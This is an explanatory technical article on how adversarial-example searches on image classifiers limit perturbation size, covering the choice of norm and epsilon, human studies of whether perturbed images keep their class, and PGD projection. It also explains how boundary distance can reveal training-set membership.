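# Limits on perturbation distance in adversarial example search, and what they mean for membership inference

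## What does it mean to search for an adversarial example near a given input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step, using examples with known labels, to lower the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high score and large otherwise.

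An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it even though the correct label is still the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to the deep learning community's attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to a set of photographs, and the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier in 2013.

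A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label, which meet at the decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary as the set of points where the two highest class scores are tied.

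A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x to give x + δ. To call a perturbation small one needs a norm, a rule that turns δ into a single size, ‖δ‖. Take δ = (−0.6, −0.8), a change to an input with only two coordinates:

- The L0 norm counts changed coordinates and gives 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 1.4.
- The L2 norm is straight-line length, √(0.36 + 0.64), and gives 1.
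- The L∞ norm is the largest single change and gives 0.8.

For a given norm and radius ε, the ball around an input x is the set of points x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This ball is round under the L2 norm and a box under the L∞ norm, where no coordinate can change by more than ε. The right norm and radius depend on the task, and a bad choice can make a result meaningless.

### Two ways to pose the search

One way to look for an adversarial example is to fix the radius beforehand and find the most damaging change inside the ball. Write L(x + δ, y) for the loss at the perturbed input, where y is the correct label. The bounded search is then:

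maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other way leaves the radius open and looks for the smallest change that works. The minimum-distance search is:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

The bounded search measures how badly the model can do on x when x moves by at most ε. The minimum-distance search measures how far x is from the nearest input with another label, which is the boundary distance of x. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the resulting perturbations "constrained" and "optimized", respectively. Either search can also be targeted, which means that the attacker accepts only one particular wrong label.

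Ties aside, the ball of radius ε contains a label change exactly when the boundary distance is at most ε. Someone who knew the boundary distance of every input in a test set could therefore work out the success rate (the share of inputs for which an adversarial example exists within the limit) at every ε, whereas someone using a bounded search has to run it again for each new ε. The bounded search does directly test a promise such as "no change below this size will fool the model". But it maximises the loss, and a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label, so the attacker still has to check which label the model outputs.

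Szegedy and colleagues posed the search in its minimum-distance form, as finding the smallest L2 perturbation that gives a chosen target label and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could solve this problem only approximately, but they found close adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective than perturbations found by searching. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every digit. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable to a person.

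*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the bounded form common. It replaced the computationally intensive optimisation with a single step, which computes how the loss responds to each input coordinate and then moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known illustration, a limit of ε = 0.007 per coordinate was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, another image network. This limit is about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

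Usually, nobody can compute either answer exactly for a deep network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a central reason such evaluations go wrong. A search can overestimate the distance to the boundary but can't underestimate it. Finding a label change at distance 0.3 proves that the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but if a search finds nothing within 0.3, there may be nothing to find or the search may have been weak.

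### An example small enough to solve by hand

Consider a classifier with two input coordinates and the score

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2

The classifier labels an input "positive" when the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 is above zero and "negative" when it is below zero. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2. The input x = (1, 1) has the score f(x) = 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, so its label is positive.

The distance from x to the line depends on how quickly a perturbation can lower the score. A perturbation δ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. For a given L2 length, δ lowers the score most when it points opposite the weight vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Each unit of distance therefore lowers the score by at most 5. The score has to fall by 5 to reach zero, so the L2 boundary distance is 5/5 = 1. The smallest perturbation that reaches the line is (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to the point (0.4,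 0.2), where the score is 3(0.4) + 4(0.2) − 2 = 0. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) uses the same general rule for linear models, dividing the score by the L2 length of the weight vector.

A bounded search on this input gives a consistent result. With an L2 limit of ε = 0.5, the lowest score within reach is 2.5, at (0.7, 0.6), and the label is unchanged. With ε = 1.2, the search reaches (0.28, 0.04), where the score is −1 and the label flips.

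A distance of 1 is a big change when the coordinates themselves are about 1. Tiny changes work on images, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with the same linear arithmetic in more dimensions. Suppose a linear score has n coordinates and its weights have average absolute size m. Moving every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n while the largest single change stays at ε, so thousands of changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the score.

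### Why the search needs a limit

If the search may change the input by any amount, the easiest way to change the label from "cat" to "dog" is to replace the image with a photograph of a dog, which the classifier would be right to call a dog. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that without constraints, the adversary may replace the given image with any image. In the linear example, an unbounded search would have no solution, because the score keeps falling as x moves against the weights.

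The distance limit supports the claim that the classifier made a mistake. That claim requires a correct label for the perturbed input, which usually no person has looked at. Goodfellow, in the 2018 lecture, describes the ball of points within ε of x as a substitute for a human labeller. Every point in the ball gets the known label of x, and ε is chosen so that this label stays correct. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class, and it is a misunderstanding to think that perturbations must be invisible. To see when ε is too large, Goodfellow looked for pairs of MNIST digits that are close together but belong to different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The nearest pair under the L2 norm was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. A search around that 4 with an L2 limit of 3 could therefore return an ordinary 9 and count it as a success.

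A minimum-distance search does not fix a maximum distance ε, so it will always return an input with a different label if one exists anywhere. Whoever reads the result must still decide whether that input is close enough to x to count as an error.

### Membership inference

Boundary distance is also useful for purposes other than fooling a model, such as membership inference. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. Samples that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records to learn how they react to a drug. An attacker who has a person's physical measurements cannot get a diagnosis from this model, but if the attacker can establish that the person's record was in the training data, they can infer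 that the person has cancer. Membership inference also has benign uses. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) imagine a client who has told a company to remove an image from its model and wants to check that it did.

The attacker does not know which samples are members, meaning samples in the training data of the target model, the model under attack. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a way around this. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target, on data the attacker chooses. The attacker therefore knows exactly which samples are members for these models, and can record how their outputs on members differ from their outputs on non-members. Later attacks sort the shadow models into IN models, which were trained on the sample in question, and OUT models, which were not. If the target behaves more like the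 IN models on that sample, the attacker guesses that the sample is a member.

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. With access to the weights (white-box access), the attacker can inspect everything, including how the loss responds to each input coordinate. With access to scores, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each label for any input they send. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the top label. Weights seem to add less than one might expect. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, summarise earlier work as finding that weights sometimes bring marginal gains over scores.

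Losing the scores looks much more serious. With a single label per sample, the obvious attack is to call correctly classified sammembers members and misclassified samples non-members. On an equal mix of members and non-members, its accuracy is 1/2 plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. One of Jebreel and Sánchez's image models scored 99.94% on its training data and 93.63% on test data, so this attack would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. To do better, a label-only attacker has to send altered versions of the sample and see when the label changes.

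### Measuring whether an attack works

Accuracy of this kind is a poor guide to privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) shows why with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. The two attacks have the same accuracy, but attack B is useless, while attack A completely exposes a small group of people.

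Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members the attack flags when it may wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members. The simplest score-based attack calls a sample a member if its loss is low. Against an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached about 60% accuracy, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was zero. Even among the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which it scores as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time.

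Some images are easy, meaning that a model gives them a low loss whether or not it has trained on them, so a single cut-off for all samples confuses easy non-members with members. Per-sample calibration addresses this by judging each sample against its own expected behaviour as a non-member. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this by fitting one bell curve to the IN models' scores on the sample and another to the OUT models' scores, then checks which curve better fits the target's score. In their comparison of attacks on CIFAR-10, LiRA had an accuracy of 63.8%, only 4.4 points above the loss attack, and a TPR of 8.4% at 0.1% FPR.

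When members are rare, most of the samples an attack flags can be non-members, even if its TPR is respectable. Jebreel and Sánchez reran LiRA on CIFAR-10 models and got a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR, which fell to 2.7% when they trained the target with stronger measures against overfitting. With a TPR of 2.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, about 96% of flagged samples are members if half of the candidates are members, but only about one in five is a member if one candidate in a hundred is.

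### Why distance might betray a member

Adversarial search is relevant to membership inference because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training points. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) infer that members should lie farther from the boundary than test points do. If so, an attacker can run a minimum-distance search around a sample and treat a large distance as a sign of membership. Label-only access is enough, because the search depends only on when the label changes.

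Doubling every number in the linear example, to 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 4, raises the score at (1, 1) from 5 to 10 and lowers the loss, but the boundary does not move and the distance is still 1. Training could in principle keep lowering the loss forever through this scaling alone. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training a linear model also moves the boundary. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent (the standard training method) on the logistic loss keeps enlarging the weights and slowly turns the boundary towards the maximum-margin position, which is as far as possible from the closest training points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theoretical treatment, presents the same result as a case of training selecting one solution among infinitely many that fit the data perfectly.

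A non-member does not influence where training places that boundary. If (1, 1) had been missing from the training data, training might have settled on 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 instead. The score at (1, 1) would then be 2 and the boundary distance 0.4, compared with 1 for the model trained on the point. Deep networks do not always follow this pattern. Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to both training and test images. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports datasets on which non-members lie farther from the boundary than members, so its attack first uses a few samples of known membership to learn whether a larger distance indicates a member or a non-member.

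## Which distance should be limited, and how large should the limit be?

A distance limit consists of a norm and a number. The norm decides which kinds of change the attacker may make at all.

Under an L0 limit, the attacker may change only a few pixels but may set them to any value, which is enough to add a stroke to a handwritten digit or put stickers on a stop sign. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly, so the result looks like a faint texture over the whole image. An L2 limit falls between the two. Because it squares each change, one big change counts more than many small ones with the same total, though the attacker can still alter a few pixels visibly.

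An L1 limit caps the total change but lets the attacker choose how to spread it across pixels. Attacks under this limit tend to make large changes to a few pixels, but they can usually succeed without doing so. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the L1 limit fixed and also capped how far any single pixel value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original attack's success, while the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%.

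A model that is robust under one norm is not necessarily robust under the others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to dense perturbations (L2 and L∞) may be much weaker against sparse ones (L0 and L1), which the available benchmarks do not cover.

### One boundary, several distances

In the linear example of the previous section, the score was f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and at x = (1, 1) it had to fall by 5 to reach the decision boundary. How far away that boundary is depends on the norm:

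- Under L1, the attacker does best to spend the whole change on x₂, which has the larger weight. Each unit lowers the score by 4, so the boundary distance is 5/4, and the smallest perturbation is (0, −1.25).
- Under L2, each unit lowers the score by at most 5, so the distance is 1, as before.
- Under L∞, both coordinates can move by the full amount at once. One unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the smallest perturbation is (−5/7, −5/7).

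The divisors 4, 5 and 7 are the L∞, L2 and L1 norms of the weight vector (3, 4). Each is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual norm of a weight vector w is the largest value that w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … can reach when the perturbation δ has size 1 or less. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is therefore the score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

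Under L0 the distance is 1, because changing x₂ alone is enough. This assumes that a coordinate can take any value. If both coordinates had to stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, x₂ could fall only to 0, which would leave a score of 1. The attacker would also have to lower x₁ by 1/3. The L0 distance would then be 2 and the L1 distance 4/3, while the other two distances would not change.

Close to a given input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model. It has no single weight vector, so the gradient (the list of how strongly the output responds to each coordinate) takes the place of the weights. Scionis and colleagues use this approximation to guess a starting radius for their search from the dual norm of the gradient.

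The choice of norm can change how membership inference attacks rank samples by boundary distance. In a linear model, the divisor is the same for every input, so all three norms rank inputs in the same order, at least when the limits on pixel values don't affect the distances. In a deep network, the gradient differs between inputs, so a sample that is farther from the boundary than another under L2 may be closer under L∞.

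### Converting a limit from one norm to another

If no coordinate changes by more than ε, a perturbation of n coordinates has an L2 norm of at most ε√n and an L1 norm of at most εn. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore permits an L2 change of up to 1.74.

Scionis and colleagues give the current reference limits for CIFAR-10 as 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. The next table shows the largest change that each limit permits, measured in the other norms, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

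| Limit | Largest L1 size | Largest L2 size | Largest L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ≤ 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L2 ≤ 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ ≤ 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

None of the three regions contains another. The L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation three and a half times as long in L2 distance as the usual L2 limit of 0.5, but that L2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, sixteen times as much as the L∞ limit does. The L1 limit allows an attacker to turn four whole pixels from black to white. To keep an L∞ search within the L2 limit, ε would have to be lowered to about 2.3/255.

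These figures are upper bounds, and an attack's perturbation may be much smaller. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the perturbations that several one-step attacks actually made on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, described earlier, is meant to move every pixel by ε. A second attack, labeled L∞ in the paper, divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε. Only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε, and most pixels move much less.

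Both attacks stayed within the same limit of 8/255. The FGSM perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.67, below the maximum possible 0.88, because black pixels cannot get darker. The second attack's perturbations averaged 0.16. An undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 points under the second attack.

Attacks with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in strength, and the ranking of defences can depend on which attack is used. Ismalej and colleagues also trained networks to withstand each attack. At 8/255, the network trained against FGSM lost 10.5 points under FGSM, while the network trained against the weaker attack lost 15.3. If each network were tested only against the attack it was trained on, the second would look more robust, because it lost only 4.4 points under the weaker attack. It would help if papers reported the measured size of their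 perturbations next to the limit.

### Where the customary limits come from

The usual L∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by object category. The first two go back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. They used adversarial training, which perturbs the training images at every step to fool the network and trains it to label the perturbed images correctly. They limited the perturbations to 0.3 for MNIST and to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. Later researchers kept these limits so that they could compare their results with those of Madry's networks.

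Some later evidence supports the limit of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the MNIST training with limits from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that it did not succeed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable, since the distortion is clearly visible at such sizes. But the training method's failure above 0.3 does not establish that a 4 is still a 4 after every pixel has moved by up to 0.3.

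A sensible L∞ limit must be below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly mid-grey, and no classifier could then recover the label.

The other two values are round numbers on the scale of an 8-bit image file, and people seem to use them mostly out of habit. Scionis and colleagues take 4/255 from the standard benchmark and call the practice of testing at one fixed ε "arbitrary". Ismalej and colleagues write that they chose their limits "to follow convention". Convention is a good reason to choose a limit when comparing a new defence with an old one, but a poor reason to believe that every image within the limit still deserves its original label.

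### Are the classes farther apart than the limit?

Goodfellow's rule was that ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct class. One way to test a limit against this rule is to measure how far apart images of different classes are.

If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each. With a limit of d/2 or more, a robust classifier would have to give that halfway image both labels, which is impossible. The limit must therefore be less than half the smallest distance between images from different classes.

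In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in the L∞ norm. For every training image in four datasets, they searched exhaustively for the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found for each dataset, and half that distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

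| Dataset | Limit that Yang and colleagues took as typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Every limit in the table passes. The customary values that differ from those in the table also pass: 0.3 is below 0.369 on MNIST, and 4/255 (0.016) is far below 0.090 on Restricted ImageNet. An MNIST limit of 0.4 fails, as does a CIFAR-10 limit of 32/255 (0.125), which some defences were designed to withstand.

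Two of the datasets needed cleaning first. SVHN contained one image that appeared twice under different labels and one very noisy image. Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 examples to get the figure of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

Yang and colleagues also proved that enough separation between classes makes perfect robustness possible in principle. Suppose r is half the smallest distance between classes, and a classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class. An input less than r from a genuine cat image is more than r from every other class, so it keeps the label "cat". The proof needs the full set of possible cat images, which nobody has, and Yang and colleagues caution that measurements on a finite dataset do not establish whether the classes are separated enough in the underlying distribution.

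The bigger weakness of this test is that it only considers images already in the dataset, and an attacker can make new ones. A sloppy 4 that most people would read as a 9 may be missing from MNIST and still lie within 0.3 of an ordinary 4. To find out whether such images exist, someone has to make them and show them to people.

### Do people still see the original class?

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for MNIST. Their method takes a test digit, finds the training digit of another class that is closest to it after small shifts and rotations, and changes the test digit towards that one as far as the limit permits. The method doesn't use a classifier, because its purpose is to change what the image really shows.

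Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with unmodified digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Limit | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified digits) | 0% | – |
| L∞ ≤ 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ ≤ 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0 (about 26 pixels changed on average) | 55% | – |

So the MNIST limit of 0.3 passes the separation test but fails this one for at least a fifth of the digits. The true share may be higher, because a better method or a more patient artist could find more failures.

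The result at 0.4 undermines one defence's mathematical guarantee that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any perturbation up to 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the defence on their 100 automatically made images, it gave the original label for 96% of them, as the guarantee implies, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's label stays the same even when a perturbation changes which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and they found that adversarial training with larger limits made networks more vulnerable to them.

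These images may not represent ordinary adversarial searches, which are designed to fool a model regardless of what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255, which was the best result at the time. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 perturbed images that fooled the network.

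An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's apparent failures. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed.

If people correctly labeled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A network could therefore score 100% on this benchmark only by labeling some images differently from how people do. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

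The study is small, and its labellers knew what it was about. They also mislabelled some clean versions of the same images, so the attack did not cause every error, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Even if the true share of invalid images were half the measured share, it would exceed the three-point improvement that the paper claims as a record.

A perturbation of 8/255 can change the class of an image even though the nearest images of different classes are almost seven times as far apart. This is partly because of the network under attack. An undefended network changes its prediction in response to patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attack doesn't need to alter the object. Most such patterns don't affect a robust network, so the attack has to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks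 on robust networks more often produce images that deceive people. A limit that is safe for testing an undefended network may therefore be too large for testing a robust one.

### Do norms measure the right thing?

Lowering ε would remove many of the invalid images. A more basic criticism is that the norms measure the wrong thing, so no value of ε would work.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because shifting and slightly rotating a CIFAR image barely changes how it looks, but in the paper's examples this changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and produced an L2 distance of at least 15.83, more than thirty times the customary limit. It is not sufficient because changing a few pixels can make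 a digit look like a different one. In an online study with 399 participants in total, people chose the correct MNIST digit only 3% of the time when about 4% of its pixels had been changed to mislead both people and a network.

This means that the limits would have allowed such images, whether or not a given attack produced them. Sharif and colleagues add that it does not make earlier adversarial examples visible or invalid.

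L2 distance also fails to match visible change in large photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 length is imperceptible on the same photograph, so any L2 limit must allow both changes or forbid both. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow similarly shows that under L0, L1 and L2, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. L∞ handles that case better, but L0 and L1 do better in others.

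Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take the criticism further and ask why an attacker would care about staying close to a particular image. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through too, so they will tolerate cropping or a strange border. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input that nobody can distinguish from the original, but found no compelling example.

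This is a strong argument against treating robustness within a small ball as security. It is a weaker argument against using the ball to study errors, where a visible change is harmless as long as the image still shows a cat. The pineapple and the redrawn digits are a more serious problem because they change the correct label.

### Perceptual distances and the case for norms

Several other distances are designed to match human vision more closely. SSIM (structural similarity) scores image quality in a way meant to match human judgement, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images into a neural network and compares the network's internal activity, with 0 for identical images. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a material and measures how much of it must move, and how far, to turn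 one image into the other, so shifting an image by one pixel produces only a small distance.

The evidence that perceptual distances work better is mixed. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS as the distance limit. In its human study, which included five conventional types of attack and two based on LPIPS, the LPIPS distance tracked how easily people noticed the change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) applied a stricter test, which was whether a distance predicts the point at which people first notice a difference. Pixel norms, the earth mover's distance, SSIM and norms of a neural network's internal activity all failed. The pixel 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest, but its value at that point still varied a lot from image to image.

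Limiting a distance that tracks how visible a change is may still fail to preserve the image's class. Swain, Kumar and colleagues object in *SPAT* (2023) that L2 treats an image's pixels as independent. Their attack compresses an image into a short code, perturbs the code and expands it again, so that the result still looks like a natural image. But a perturbed code can expand into a natural image of a different class, so they had to add a term to the compressor's training to make this less likely.

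Tramèr and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. If a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, anyone could use it to classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem. Until that problem is solved, researchers will have to test classifiers with an imperfect distance.

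Plain norms have practical advantages. Anyone can compute them exactly with simple arithmetic, so two laboratories will get the same number for the same pair of images. LPIPS depends on the network that computes it, and that network can make mistakes, which a search might exploit. Norms also have simple geometry, which makes it possible to prove guarantees and to keep a search inside the limit with little computation. Shirian and colleagues say the convention makes comparisons between attacks and models reproducible, but they acknowledge that closeness in a norm is not the same as looking similar.

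This seems a reasonable defence of norms as a measuring standard, but it doesn't justify any particular limit ε, such as 0.4 on MNIST.

### What recent work does

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the norms and adds perceptual measures. Shirian and colleagues limit L1 and also report LPIPS and a related measure, DISTS. Their L1 limits are 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, while Scionis and colleagues use 12 and 40, so L1 has no conventional limit. Other attacks include perception in the search. *DASH* (2025) describes one that adds the visible colour difference to what the search minimises, and others that confine the change to fine detail, where people are less likely to notice it.

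Researchers have also used the 8/255 limit on models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses it for its main results and repeats the attack at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255. Its perturbed images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the originals, while re-saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Such comparisons are much more informative than ε alone. The paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim it is invisible.

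*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could tell perturbed images from clean ones. Participants saw 25 of each and correctly identified 42% of the perturbed images when the limit was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255. In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of the two least visible attacks.

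## How do search algorithms enforce the limit?

Most attacks on a neural network take many small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves the input in a direction that raises the loss. Nothing in this procedure keeps the input near its starting point, so the algorithm needs another rule to limit the distance. The choice of rule affects what anyone can conclude when the search stops.

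### Projection

Projection moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows every gradient step with a projection, and it is the standard attack for a fixed limit. Madry and colleagues used this L∞ version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

new point = Π( old point + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the old point, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The step size is α, and Π is the projection onto the ball of radius ε around x. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one such step from x with α = ε.

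The projection of a perturbation δ that is too large depends on the norm:

- Under L∞, the algorithm clips each coordinate separately, so δᵢ becomes min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε).
- Under L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation without turning it, so δ becomes δ · ε/‖δ‖₂.
- Under L1, it reduces the size of every coordinate by the same amount τ and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than τ. It chooses τ so that the remaining sizes add up to ε.

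In the earlier linear example, the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and x = (1, 1). Suppose a step produces δ = (−0.9, −1.2) and the limit is ε = 1.

| Norm | Size of δ | δ after projection | Score at x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.1 | (−0.35, −0.65) | 1.35 |
| L2 | 1.5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 |
| L∞ | 1.2 | (−0.9, −1) | −1.7 |

The L2 projection lands exactly on the decision boundary, because this input is an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L∞ projection lands past the boundary, which is only 0.71 away in that norm, and the L1 projection falls short of it, because the L1 distance is 1.25.

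The most damaging point within the L1 limit is (0, −1), which gives a score of 1, rather than the point the projection returned. A projection only finds the allowed point nearest to where the last step ended, so the search needs further steps to reach the most damaging one. L1 attacks also tend to change few pixels because subtracting τ sets small changes to zero. For example, it would turn δ = (−0.2, −1.4) into (0, −1).

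PGD always returns a point within ε of x, even if the search goes badly. If the model mislabels it, the point is an adversarial example within the limit, and the attacker does not need to check its distance.

Madry and colleagues started each search from a random point in the ball. They took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where ε was 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where ε was 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so even a search that started at x could reach the edge of the ball and then move along it. When they repeated the search from 100,000 random starts around the same image, the final losses were very similar, although the points themselves were far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

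More steps lowered the measured accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist these attacks, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

Some of the remaining failures come from the loss that PGD maximises. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two perturbed versions of one image, both within 8/255. In the first, the model gave the correct label a probability of 30.25% and none of the nine other labels more than 20.24%, so the attack failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct label had 34.74% but one wrong label had 57.45%, so the attack succeeded despite a lower loss of 1.057. PGD would rank the failed version higher. *SDM* instead maximises the probability of the most probable wrong label minus that of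 the correct label.

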